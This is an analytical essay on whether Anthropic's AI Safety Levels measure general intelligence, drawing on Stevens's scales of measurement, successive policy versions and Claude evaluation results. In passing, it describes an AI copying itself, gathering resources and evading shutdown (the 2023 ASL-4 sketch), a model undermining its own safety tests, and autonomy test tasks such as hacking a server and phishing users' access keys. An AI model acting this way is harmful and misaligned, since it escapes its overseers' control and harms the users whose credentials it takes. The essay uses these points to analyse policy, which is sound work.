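*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by what people can infer from their numbers. The simplest scales use numbers only as names, like those on football shirts. On an ordinal scale, the order of the numbers also means something. On an interval scale, such as Centigrade, equal gaps between numbers stand for equal differences. On a ratio scale, such as length, it also makes sense to say that one thing is twice another.

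Safety levels are ordinal. ASL-3 is above ASL-2, but nobody can say whether the step from ASL-2 to ASL-3 is as big as the step from ASL-3 to ASL-4. It therefore isn't useful to say that a company with one model at ASL-1 and another at ASL-3 is at ASL-2 on average. Anthropic could rename its first three levels 5, 20 and 21 without losing any information, because the order would be the same.

Stevens gives the hardness of minerals as a classic ordinal scale and also mentions scales of intelligence. ASLs and many intelligence scales are therefore both ordinal, but two ordinal scales can put the same things in different orders. Geologists rank the hardness of minerals by which ones scratch which. Diamond scratches corundum, the mineral in rubies and sapphires, so it ranks higher for hardness, but corundum is denser. Someone who used the hardness scale to rank minerals by density would wrongly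 put diamond above corundum.

Stevens advises finding out what a scale ranks by looking at the rule for assigning its numbers. The 2023 rule for ASL-3 concerned misuse and autonomy, and applying it did not require comparing one model's general ability with another's.

This doesn't settle the matter, because a rule can rank things by a trait it never mentions. A teacher who lines up pupils by age will also get them roughly in order of height. The levels could match general ability in the same way, so the strong claim needs testing against cases.

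### The same model at two levels

In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic said a model could drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if the world's defences improved or if dangerous information spread.

Suppose that in January a model can explain a step that is crucial to making a biological weapon and isn't in any textbook, so Anthropic places it at ASL-3. By June, every company that sells synthetic DNA has started to screen its customers thoroughly, and the explanation is of little use to someone who can't get the materials. Anthropic moves the model to ASL-2. The model hasn't changed, so its general ability is the same as in January, and the level must depend on something else as well.

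In the footnote's other route, somebody publishes the missing step online. People could then find the step without the model, so the model would add less danger to the world and its level could fall, even though the world had become more dangerous.

By version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic had partly closed this second route by fixing its baseline at the online resources of 2023, so information that leaked later no longer counted in the model's favour.

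Defences still mattered in version 2.2, though less visibly. Anthropic required ASL-3 safeguards at CBRN-3, the lower weapons threshold, partly because it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to offset the danger. For cyberattack skills, it thought stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use similar skills.

Other companies can also affect the safeguards. In 2023, Anthropic refused to let rivals' language models lower its own models' levels. By May 2025, it had allowed an exception. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

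A competitor can also lead Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor that adopts a much better safeguard, provided Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost. A decision at another company could therefore weaken or strengthen Claude's safeguards without any change in Claude's abilities.

A model's level could also rise without retraining, but this is a weaker counterexample. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic counted what a model could do with the best available techniques for drawing out its abilities, such as better prompts, extra tools or a little more training. If researchers discovered a better technique, a model already on sale might then pass the ASL-3 tests. A defender of the strong claim could reasonably say that the technique had also raised the model's general ability, so g and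 L rose together.

### Levels that depend on what the developer knows

A model can also move between levels because its developer learns more about it. Anthropic designed its 2023 tests to give early warning, so it expected some models to pass the test for a level while still slightly below the real threshold. Such a model would get the stronger containment measures anyway. A company with more precise tests could leave a smaller margin and might keep the same model at ASL-2.

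Version 2.2 gave uncertainty a larger role. In its glossary, Anthropic describes the ASL-3 Standard as the safeguards required "when a model cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate". To certify a model, staff had to argue convincingly that they had considered every important way people might misuse it and had strong evidence from tests that it lacked the necessary skills. They also had to show that realistic attackers could not get much more out of it than the testers had, and forecast how far it might improve before the next round of tests. If they couldn't do all this, they had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 under this rule.

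In simplified form, the rule is

L = 3 if P(d ≥ t | E) > ε, and otherwise L = 2,

where d is the model's dangerous ability, t is the threshold, E is the evidence from testing, and ε is the chance of a mistake that the company will accept. Anthropic gives no figure for ε, but suppose it is 2%. After the first tests, staff think there is a 10% chance that the model is over the threshold, so they apply ASL-3 safeguards. They then run a long trial in which volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help. The volunteers do badly, the estimate falls to 1%, and staff go back to ASL-2. Neither the model's dangerous ability nor its general ability has changed.

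Anthropic warned that, for a substantial period, it might be unable to rule out the risk from models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold. During that period, a model would have ASL-3 safeguards because the evidence was incomplete.

A defender of the strong claim could reasonably reply to these examples that the claim is about the level a model deserves, meaning the level a developer with complete knowledge would choose. Mistakes and precautions don't count against this version of the claim. Similarly, a faulty thermometer is still meant to measure temperature, even though it gives different readings for the same room.

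I think this reply answers the examples of uncertainty but not those of defences. A developer who knew everything about a model would still have reason to lower its level when the world became better protected. The reply also makes the strong claim much less useful, because people can look up only the levels a company has actually assigned.

### A less able model at a higher level

The third premise could fail even if the world and the evidence stayed fixed, because a specialized model may be more dangerous than one that is far more capable overall. In 2023, Anthropic listed three ways a model could increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe: spreading dangerous abilities to more people, making attacks cheaper, or making new kinds of attack possible. A model doesn't need a wide range of skills to do any of these.

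Biology is the obvious place to look for such a specialist, because biologists already use models trained on protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. AlphaFold, which Morris and colleagues rate as Superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins, can't draft a letter or add up a bill. Other models propose new proteins or stretches of DNA. As a precaution, some of their developers have excluded the sequences of human-infecting viruses from the training data.

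These models show that a system can be highly skilled in biology without having general ability, but they don't show that a specialized model would reach ASL-3. The CBRN-3 threshold concerns help for people with basic technical training. A beginner may get little use from a program that takes in one sequence and produces another, because they need an explanation of what to do with the result, which a chatbot is better at giving.

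A narrow model might be more useful to experts. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the design of novel weapons as one way a model could reach CBRN-4, the threshold for helping a state's weapons programme. A state programme already has people who can do the laboratory work, so a model that only improved the design might help it a great deal. A narrow model could therefore be more likely to reach the higher threshold than the lower one.

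In the current version, from July 2026, Anthropic requires that the model replace a world-leading specialist for the whole project, so a model that helped only with design would probably fall short. The argument from specialised biology models is therefore weaker against this version than against the 2025 policy.

Another example is Anthropic's 2023 autonomy test, whose five sample tasks were all computing jobs. Besides the web page and the insulting language model, they included breaking into a deliberately flawed server, writing a program that spread across poorly protected machines, and setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's service to collect customers' access keys. A model that passed three of the five would have triggered the ASL-3 procedure, even if it knew nothing about medicine, law or history.

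That model would still have needed some common sense, because Anthropic deliberately left details out of many of the instructions and expected the model to work them out. The test covered a narrow subject but measured more than technical knowledge. In 2024, Anthropic stopped treating these skills as a reason for ASL-3, so this example applies only to the first version of the policy.

### Three invented systems

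An example shows why the formula would fail for a dangerous specialist. Pipette is a specialised biology model. Secretary is a broad assistant whose developers removed most of the dangerous biology from its training data. Polymath is a broad assistant that also knows the dangerous biology. The scores are made up and run from 0 to 100. In this example, a model that scores at least 70 in dangerous biology needs ASL-3 safeguards, and any other model stays at ASL-2.

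| | Pipette | Secretary | Polymath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Mathematics | 20 | 75 | 85 |
| Office work | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| Programming | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Dangerous biology | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| **Average (g)** | **24** | **66** | **84** |
| **Level (L)** | **3** | **2** | **3** |

If f never falls, then

f(24) ≤ f(66) ≤ f(84).

Putting in the levels gives 3 ≤ 2 ≤ 3, which is false. Reversing the scale, so that a higher level means less general ability, also fails, because Polymath is more able than Secretary and has a higher level.

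Stevens would have been wary of the averages because, strictly speaking, they make sense only if equal gaps between scores represent equal differences in ability, which nobody has shown for these scores. But he accepted medians for ordinal scales, and the median scores of 5, 80 and 85 put the systems in the same order. The argument depends only on that order, so stretching or squeezing the scale of general ability without changing the order wouldn't affect it.

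The levels would rise with the scores if the formula gave biology enough weight. If the other four subjects share the remaining weight equally, Pipette overtakes Secretary once dangerous biology counts for about 48% of the total. But few people would call that a measure of general ability, since knowledge of dangerous biology would count for almost as much as writing, mathematics, office work and programming combined.

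The example shows only that a rule based on danger can give a different order from a ranking by general ability. Its scores are made up, so it isn't evidence that anyone has built or will build a model like Pipette.

### The chess program

The best-known specialist in Anthropic's scheme is the chess program at ASL-1. Its low level shows that the levels don't grade skill in a single domain, but that isn't enough to refute the strong claim.

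A program that only plays chess has very little general ability and would score 0 in all five subjects in the table. A rule under which the safety level never falls as g rises would therefore put it at the lowest level, where Anthropic put it. Someone who believed the strong claim could cite the chess program as evidence for it.

Anthropic's own description could support reading the safety levels as levels of intelligence. The post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* says that ASL-1 is for models with "very basic capabilities" and gives chess-playing bots as its example. That is an odd description of programs that play chess better than any human, unless "capabilities" means the range of things a model can do or the dangerous things it can do. If it means the range, ASL-1 sounds like the bottom of a scale of general ability. The 2023 definition supports the meaning about danger,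 because it puts the chess program at ASL-1 for obviously posing no risk of catastrophe.

The other ASL-1 example from 2023, a 2018 language model, could do a wider range of things than a chess program. That doesn't settle the question either, because the strong claim allows models of different ability to share a level.

It is more useful to compare the chess program with Pipette, another specialist. Suppose chess becomes a sixth subject in the table, and the chess program scores 100 in it while Pipette scores 0. The chess program's average is then about 17 and Pipette's is 20. They are almost equally limited, but the chess program is at ASL-1 and Pipette is at ASL-3, because biology can help someone cause a catastrophe and chess can't.

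### Models trained to do everything

A defender of the strong claim might object that Anthropic doesn't make chess programs or Pipettes. It makes Claude, a general-purpose model, and Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its commitments mainly concerned future, more powerful versions of Claude. Perhaps dangerous abilities and general ability always rise together in models like that. If so, dangerous ability is a rising function of general ability, d = h(g). If the level is in turn a rising function of dangerous ability, L = T(d), then

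L = T(h(g)),

which is the strong claim again, with f as the combination of h and T. The levels would then rank these models correctly by general ability, even though Anthropic had never set out to do so.

The testing rules give this argument some support. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to test a new model fully only if effective compute had grown fourfold since the last full tests, or if six months of improvements in techniques such as fine-tuning had built up. A model that had made less progress normally stayed at its current level without further tests. This makes sense only if dangerous abilities seldom appear without broader progress.

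But the formula requires the two kinds of ability to always rise together, not just tend to. A developer could deliberately break the pattern by removing dangerous material from the training data, as Secretary's developers did. Anthropic also allowed for differences between subjects. If it couldn't put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it could temporarily switch to a model less capable "in a particular domain". Specifying a domain would make little sense if all of a model's abilities had to rise and fall together.

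The lockstep argument also leaves out the world's defences. Even if dangerous ability depended only on general ability, the level would still depend on those defences, so the full formula would be L = T(h(g), b), where b is the state of the world. At any one moment, b is the same for every model, so the ranking could work. But b can change over several years, and a newer, more able model could then have a lower level than an older one had when it was released.

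How closely dangerous and general abilities rise together has to be measured in actual models. If the connection is strong, it supports the weak claim that a higher safety level is some evidence of greater general ability. In a primary school, children with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older. A stranger could make reasonable guesses about reading from shoe size, but shoe size doesn't measure reading, so large feet aren't a reason to put a seven-year-old in the top reading group.

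### Why the levels have an order

Another argument for the strong claim is that level 3 is higher than level 2, so a model at level 3 must have more of something, and intelligence seems a natural candidate.

The levels are ordered by their safeguards. In 2023, Anthropic made these cumulative, so a company that meets ASL-3 must also do everything that ASL-2 requires. But a model at ASL-3 doesn't have to have every ability of a model at ASL-2. Pipette, for example, needs all of Secretary's safeguards and more, but it can't do Secretary's job.

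By 2025, Anthropic's sets of required safeguards did not always contain one another. Anthropic required ASL-3 security at both CBRN-3 and AI R&D-4, but it added ASL-3 deployment measures at CBRN-3 and a written safety case at AI R&D-4, so neither set is simply higher. Ranking them would mean deciding whether a written safety case is a stronger precaution than a set of deployment measures, and that would not show which model was more intelligent.

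## Whether ASL-4 would mean near-AGI

The middle claim could be true even if the levels don't rank intelligence, because a model might have to come close to AGI before it became dangerous enough for ASL-4. Anthropic's text supports this claim better than the strong one, because Anthropic compares models with highly skilled people both in its guesses about ASL-4 and in its later research thresholds.

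### Anthropic's guess in 2023

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic guessed that ASL-4 would involve "one or more of the following":

- AI models have become the main source of national security risk in a major area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Security professionals who talked about cybersecurity would then mostly mean attacks that AI assisted or carried out. A related sign would be that releasing the model without safeguards could kill millions of people.
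- A model can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely, although people could still stop it with a focused effort.
- A model's weights would massively boost a malicious AI programme, for instance by making it much more likely to build a system that meets the other criteria.

In short, Anthropic expected an ASL-4 system to beat the best humans in "some key areas of concern" but not "across the board".

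That sentence leaves open whether an ASL-4 system would be an AGI. The first half doesn't imply AGI, because a system could beat the best humans in a few areas and be poor at everything else. The second half doesn't rule out AGI. It rules out only a system that beats the best humans everywhere, which would be superintelligent. A system could be worse than the best lawyers and doctors and still know as much law and medicine as a well-educated adult.

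The summary is also stricter than the list. A model about as good as an average hacker could become the main source of cyberattacks if criminals could run a hundred thousand copies of it cheaply. It would then meet the first criterion without being better than the best humans at anything. Anthropic warned that its guesses would probably bear little resemblance to the final version, so neither the list nor the summary is a very reliable guide to it.

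Anthropic also sketched the safeguards, which suggest it had a fairly capable system in mind. It wanted stealing the model to be prohibitively expensive for states, even if many employees and the model itself helped. Before relying on any test, staff would have to consider whether the model could systematically undermine it, and they would need evidence that the model would not try to undermine the safety measures. But the safeguards have to be strong enough for every kind of model that needs them, so a model that specialized narrowly in biological weapons would get the same precautions, including those against cheating on tests.

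Anthropic never defined ASL-5, but it thought a system that could fully automate scientific research might belong above ASL-4. Such a system would do a large share of the world's expert mental work. If it does belong there, a model that had only just reached ASL-4 might still be well short of AGI on a demanding definition.

### Why "one or more" matters

Let M stand for the misuse criterion, R for replication, A for the boost to AI research, and G for being at or near AGI. The middle claim is then

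(M or R or A) implies G,

which is true only if M implies G, R implies G and A implies G. Someone who shows that a model can't transform AI research without being near-AGI has established only the last of these.

Suppose a museum gives free tickets to children and to professors of art history. A visitor with a free ticket might know a great deal about art, but the ticket alone isn't a good reason to think so. It would help to know why the visitor got it.

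The middle claim could still be right most of the time. If each model is counted under the criterion it meets first, then

P(G | ASL-4) = P(M first) × P(G | M first) + P(R first) × P(G | R first) + P(A first) × P(G | A first).

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the chance a model is near-AGI is 20% if it qualifies for ASL-4 through misuse, 50% through replication and 80% through research. If 60% of ASL-4 models qualify through misuse, 10% through replication and 30% through research, the overall chance is 0.12 + 0.05 + 0.24, or 41%. If the shares are 10%, 10% and 80%, it is 71%. Reaching ASL-4 would be weak evidence of near-AGI in the first case and fairly good evidence in the second. The strength of this evidence depends on which dangerous ability tends to arrive first, and the level alone doesn't show that.

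### The three routes and two definitions of AGI

How far each route falls short of AGI depends on how AGI is defined. Hendrycks and colleagues require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which means great breadth but only moderate skill. METR requires the ability to automate the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, which means both breadth and expertise.

| Route to ASL-4 in 2023 | Must the model match a well-educated adult? | Must it do most non-physical work at an expert level? |
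|---|---|---|
| Main source of risk in a major area | No, a specialist in one kind of attack could qualify | No |
| Indefinite replication in the real world | Partly, since it needs planning, persistence and some practical sense | No |
| Massive boost to a malicious AI programme | Not necessarily, since excellent coding help might be enough | No, though a system that ran the whole programme would come closer |

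A model could qualify for ASL-4 because of the risk of misuse if it were extremely good at finding flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them. It might still be hopeless at planning a lesson or negotiating a lease. If Anthropic announced that a new Claude had qualified this way, people could reasonably guess that it was also good at planning lessons, but they would be basing that guess on what they knew about Claude rather than on the ASL-4 rating.

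Replication takes a wider mix of skills. A computer worm copies itself without any intelligence, but it can't open a new account when a hosting company closes the old one. To last indefinitely, a model would have to earn or steal money, rent computers, notice when people were trying to stop it, and keep track of its plans for months. This would be difficult for a model with serious long-term memory problems, though it might get by with notes in a file. Such problems were the main gap in the systems that fell short of Hendrycks and colleagues' standard. But a replicating model wouldn't need to know much medicine, history or law, just as many human fugitives support themselves and stay hidden without being experts in anything.

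As worded in 2023, Anthropic's research criterion required only a massive boost to somebody else's programme, which is much less than doing the research itself. Thieves could get such a boost just by saving the cost of training, since they could modify a finished model. Anthropic's later thresholds are much higher.

### The research thresholds since 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development. According to the changelog in the current policy, Anthropic worried that such a system could make AI improve faster than staff could test it. It also thought this ability might be an early sign that AI would soon automate research in other fields. This second concern gives the middle claim some support, since Anthropic saw AI research as a step toward something broader.

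Anthropic has rewritten the threshold several times since then.

| In force from | What AI must do to reach the threshold | Value as evidence of general ability |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Significantly advance AI development | Unclear, because "significantly" could cover many kinds of help |
| March 2025, AI R&D-4 | Do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Moderate, because it is a whole job but a junior one |
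| March 2025, AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute | Moderate, because a system might do this without being able to do anyone's whole job |
| February 2026 | Compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one | Moderate, for the same reason |
| July 2026 | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Strong for replacing everyone, weaker for doubling the pace |

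Anthropic had not declared any of these thresholds crossed when it published its Risk Report in August 2026, which covers its models up to 15 July.

The two thresholds of March 2025 weaken the middle claim. Anthropic required ASL-4 security only for AI R&D-5, so AI R&D-4, the more human-like of the two, didn't lead to ASL-4.

Anthropic itself hasn't always distinguished AI R&D-4 from ASL-4. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) quotes a passage in which the company calls its threshold for automated research "our AI Safety Level 4 threshold for autonomous AI R&D". In that passage, Anthropic explains why it started writing sabotage risk reports, which it ties to AI R&D-4 in its policy updates. A reader would naturally think that an ASL-4 model could do a researcher's job. The passage is probably the best excuse for saying "ASL-4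 means near-AGI", even though it doesn't match the safeguards in the policy.

To rule out both thresholds, Anthropic planned to check whether a model could do something easier, a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. If it couldn't, staff would conclude that it couldn't automate research either. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in October that Anthropic's models had not yet reached the threshold that would require a written case about misaligned models. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and that doing so relied on more subjective assessments than it would like.

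Two weeks later, Anthropic removed all mention of the junior researcher from its policy. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version afterwards. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists among its evidence five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

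### What doubling the pace means

The February 2026 wording, "two years of progress in one", could mean that AI capabilities improved twice as fast, or only that researchers became twice as productive. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress, because they might run out of good ideas or computing power. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant that capabilities improved twice as fast.

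Anthropic gives an example in a footnote to the current version. Suppose computing power triples in a normal year and better algorithms make it three times as useful. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. A company moving twice as fast would fit two years of progress into one, so its effective compute would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

Anthropic compares the pace with what it would otherwise expect and with the fastest progress it has seen without much help from AI over at least three generations of models. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the speed-up, rather than, say, hiring more people.

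In the July revision, Anthropic decided that a model would not meet the threshold if it made research far more productive but the overall pace of progress stayed the same because progress was getting harder for other reasons. In that case, there might be no reason to expect the pace to rise later. The same model could therefore put one company over the threshold and leave another below it, if the second was short of computing power. The pace of progress depends on a lot besides what the model can do, so it is a poor measure of general ability.

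The August 2026 Risk Report gives another reason not to treat doubling as a sign of AGI. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, quotes the report at length in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's main worry is a runaway process in which AI research speeds itself up and effective compute grows by a factor of between 10³ and 10¹⁰ in one year. At ninefold growth a year, this would take about three to ten and a half years. Anthropic describes a doubling as "a potential early warning". It chose a threshold that it expects a company to cross before the most dramatic changes, so crossing it wouldn't show that those changes had happened.

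### How close Anthropic's models have come

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its models could not yet replace its whole research staff. One piece of evidence was CoBench, which tests whether models can find the underlying causes of problems that came up in Anthropic's own work and that somebody eventually solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in the year, could already solve reliably. The company's strongest internal model, Model 2, found the cause in 62.8% of cases. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score about 85%.

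Even 85% might not be enough, since each problem in the set had a known answer. Much of a senior researcher's job is choosing problems without knowing whether they have answers. According to Mowshowitz, the report singles out senior researchers as especially hard to replace, but a substantial number of engineers think models could fully replace junior staff within several months. If they are right, a model may soon be able to do what AI R&D-4 described, and the current policy has no threshold for that capability.

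The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic considers its research significantly faster because of AI, but not twice as fast. The company's clearest tests can no longer detect improvement because models do too well on them. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company sees signs that its models' ability to do automated research is accelerating.

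The same Risk Report may contain a real example of one dangerous ability arriving before another. The May 2026 revision narrowed the novel-weapons threshold from AI that could "significantly help" such groups to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its models may significantly help these groups but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic might therefore have had to declare the threshold crossed while also saying that the same models couldn't replace its researchers.

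So whether a model has crossed a threshold also depends partly on how the threshold is worded. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would prefer them to honour thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count. Anthropic said it made the May change to match the threshold more closely to the threat it was worried about, and a narrower threshold may well do that.

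### Does automating AI research take general ability?

The middle claim is most plausible for research. An AI researcher reads papers, designs experiments, writes and debugs code, works out whether a result is noise, and explains it to colleagues. Somebody also has to decide which ideas should get the company's limited computing power, which takes judgement researchers often call taste. Anthropic says it has strong incentives to make its models good at both the technical work and the judgement.

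A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI hallucinating misleading information* argues that Anthropic's staff are among the most capable people in the world at what they do, so a model that could replace them could replace workers in many other jobs. This inference is less reliable for AI than for people. Someone who can do AI research could probably learn to process insurance claims, but AI can be excellent at things people find hard and poor at things they find easy.

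AI research also suits AI systems. The work is done on computers, many experiments produce a score, and a system can repeat those that need little compute thousands of times. Anthropic gives a similar reason for concentrating its tests on AI research, writing that the field "likely plays to AI systems' current strengths".

A system might even make up for poor taste by trying more ideas. If a researcher tests 20 ideas a year and one in ten works, that makes two successes. A system whose ideas work one time in 200 would have ten successes if it could test 2,000 a year. This would work better for small experiments than for training a large model from scratch, because each test has to take little time and compute.

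AI has already automated much more of the coding than of the rest of the job. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase in May 2026. In a recurring test, Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

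Model 2 may be another example of uneven progress. It scored 8 points higher than Mythos Preview on CoBench and 12.5 points higher than Mythos 5, a later model. But on a broad index of capabilities it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. He suspects that the index underrates Model 2, perhaps because Anthropic didn't try to give an internal model many general skills. Points on the two scales aren't comparable, and this is only one model, but the result is what one would expect if research ability could improve faster than general ability.

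The coding figures also contain some evidence for the other side. Tom's Hardware reports that the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, yet the company's research was less than twice as fast. More code doesn't always mean more useful work, but something other than coding still seems to be holding research back. If it is judgement, AI will need a much wider range of skills before it can automate the whole process, as defenders of the middle claim would expect. It could also be computing power, in which case even an AGI might struggle to double the pace.

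### Which version survives

A model could reach ASL-4 without being near AGI. It could qualify through a single kind of attack under Anthropic's 2023 sketch, or by helping a state's weapons programme under the 2025 policy. Anthropic never made AGI potential the test for ASL-4, though the Future of Life Institute's table did.

A model that could replace every research scientist and engineer at Anthropic, at a competitive cost, would probably be near-AGI by METR's definition. It would be doing months-long projects at an expert level, including the planning and judgement, and many other office jobs need similar skills. It might not meet the definition used by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires parity across the whole range of abilities, because it could still have a serious gap in something that researchers rarely need.

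If a model doubled the pace of AI progress, that would support the claim that AGI may be near, but the model itself might not be near-AGI. It could be too narrow to qualify and still help its makers build an AGI much sooner than they otherwise would have.

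## Whether higher levels have gone to more capable models

The weak claim is only that safety level and ability roughly match, so the argument against ranking models by level doesn't refute it. In its model reports, Anthropic (2026) names the level or the safeguards for most of the Claude models it has released since February 2025, and this record supports the weak claim. But a reader learns little from the levels that they couldn't guess from the models' names and release dates, and since late 2025 every new model has had much the same protections.

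### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

The best single comparison is between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on the same day in May 2025 and gave mostly the same tests. Opus 4 got ASL-3 protections, while Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2.

Anthropic's previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the weapons threshold for ASL-2, but it had improved on some of the biology tasks that staff use as stand-ins for weapons work. After releasing it, Anthropic decided to give stronger protections to its "next, most advanced model" even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It wanted the protections ready early and expected to need practice in running them. "Most advanced" is a judgement about general ability, so the first ASL-3 label went to the stronger model partly by design.

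The protections were narrow, and someone using Opus 4 to write a wedding speech would probably never have noticed them. Classifiers checked requests and answers, at first only for help with biological weapons. Anthropic also put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights. For example, two people had to approve any access to the weights, and a limit on outgoing data made it harder to copy such large files unnoticed.

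Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) explains how the company chose the two levels. One team tested the models, a second team criticised its report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. The testers examined versions saved at different points in training and found that some did better on weapons questions, while others did better on cyberattacks or autonomy. To be cautious, they used the highest score any version achieved. Abilities in these areas evidently don't always improve together, even during the training of a single model.

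Staff could rule out the need for ASL-3 protections for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4, so they applied the protections to Opus 4 without having determined that it needed them.

One trial shows how fine the difference between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 was. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used only the internet, while the other groups could also use Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans, and the average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for the group with Sonnet 4, and 63% for the group with Opus 4.

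Anthropic had decided beforehand that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 helped people do 2.53 times as well, which was below the lower threshold, but staff thought it was too close to rule out ASL-3. Sonnet 4's figure was 1.70. Every participant made at least one critical mistake.

This is fairly weak evidence about either model. The margins of error were 11 to 13 points, so the ranges for the two models overlap, and Anthropic tested an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the final one. The trial also could not have shown that a model was over the upper line, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high.

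The other tests show a similar but less consistent pattern. The table also includes SWE-bench Verified, a general programming test in which a model has to fix real software bugs. Its scores come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*.

| Test | Opus 4 (ASL-3) | Sonnet 4 (ASL-2) | 3.7 Sonnet (ASL-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in weapons plans over internet alone | 2.53 times | 1.70 times | 1.53 times |
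| First long virology task (0 to 1) | 0.83 | 0.55 | Lower than both |
| Second long virology task (0 to 1) | 0.72 | 0.635 | Lower than both |
| Virology questions with images | Highest | Lowest | In between |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts, out of 33 | 17 | 17 | 18 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.5% | 72.7% | Lower than both |

On the long virology tasks, Anthropic took a score below 0.5 as a reason to rule out ASL-3 and a score above 0.8 as a sign that a model needed it. Opus 4 scored above 0.8 on one task and between 0.5 and 0.8 on the other. Sonnet 4 scored between 0.5 and 0.8 on both.

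Sonnet 4 led Opus 4 by only 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, which amounts to one of its 500 problems. That result alone gives no reason to expect different safety levels. But Anthropic says that Sonnet 4 does not match Opus 4 in most domains, and that Opus 4 is much better at long tasks that take thousands of steps. So the model that was more capable overall did get the higher level, as the weak claim predicts. The gap between the models was widest in some of the dangerous skills that determine the level.

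### Claude Haiku 4.5 and its larger relatives

In a second example, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, under ASL-2 in October 2025, two weeks after it released the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3. This case also fits the weak claim.

As with Opus 4, Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Sonnet 4.5 was over the ASL-3 threshold, but had not determined that it was. Anthropic could rule this out for Haiku 4.5, a small model that did worse on most of the dangerous-capability tests than Sonnet 4, which was at ASL-2.

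Haiku 4.5 was closer to the larger models at ordinary work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* says that it programs about as well as Sonnet 4 and is better at operating a computer. One customer, the coding company Augment, found that it performed 90% as well as Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4 had tied with Opus 4 on SWE-bench, so Haiku 4.5, an ASL-2 model released in October, was probably about as good at that kind of programming as Opus 4, an ASL-3 model released in May.

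Anthropic's own account of this decision could mislead people. In its model report for Haiku 4.5, Anthropic writes that its larger models "are more capable and so we released them under the ASL-3 Standard", an explanation that leaves out danger. The launch announcement does mention danger, giving Haiku's limited risk with weapons as the reason for ASL-2. In its report on the launch, The Decoder, an AI news site, described ASL-3 as the category for "high‑capability models", which readers could easily take for a grade of intelligence.

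### Eighteen comparisons

Anthropic released nine models under a named ASL Standard between February 2025 and February 2026. Three were at ASL-2 (3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5) and six at ASL-3 (Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6). That makes 18 pairs of models with different levels.

Going by Anthropic's descriptions, the ASL-3 model is the more capable one in at least 17 of the 18 pairs (94%), far more often than the weak claim requires. The doubtful pair is Opus 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic calls Opus 4.1 more capable than Haiku 4.5 and only an incremental improvement on Opus 4, so Opus 4 is probably more capable than Haiku 4.5 too. The 18 pairs overlap a great deal because they come from only nine models, so the figure for future models could be quite different.

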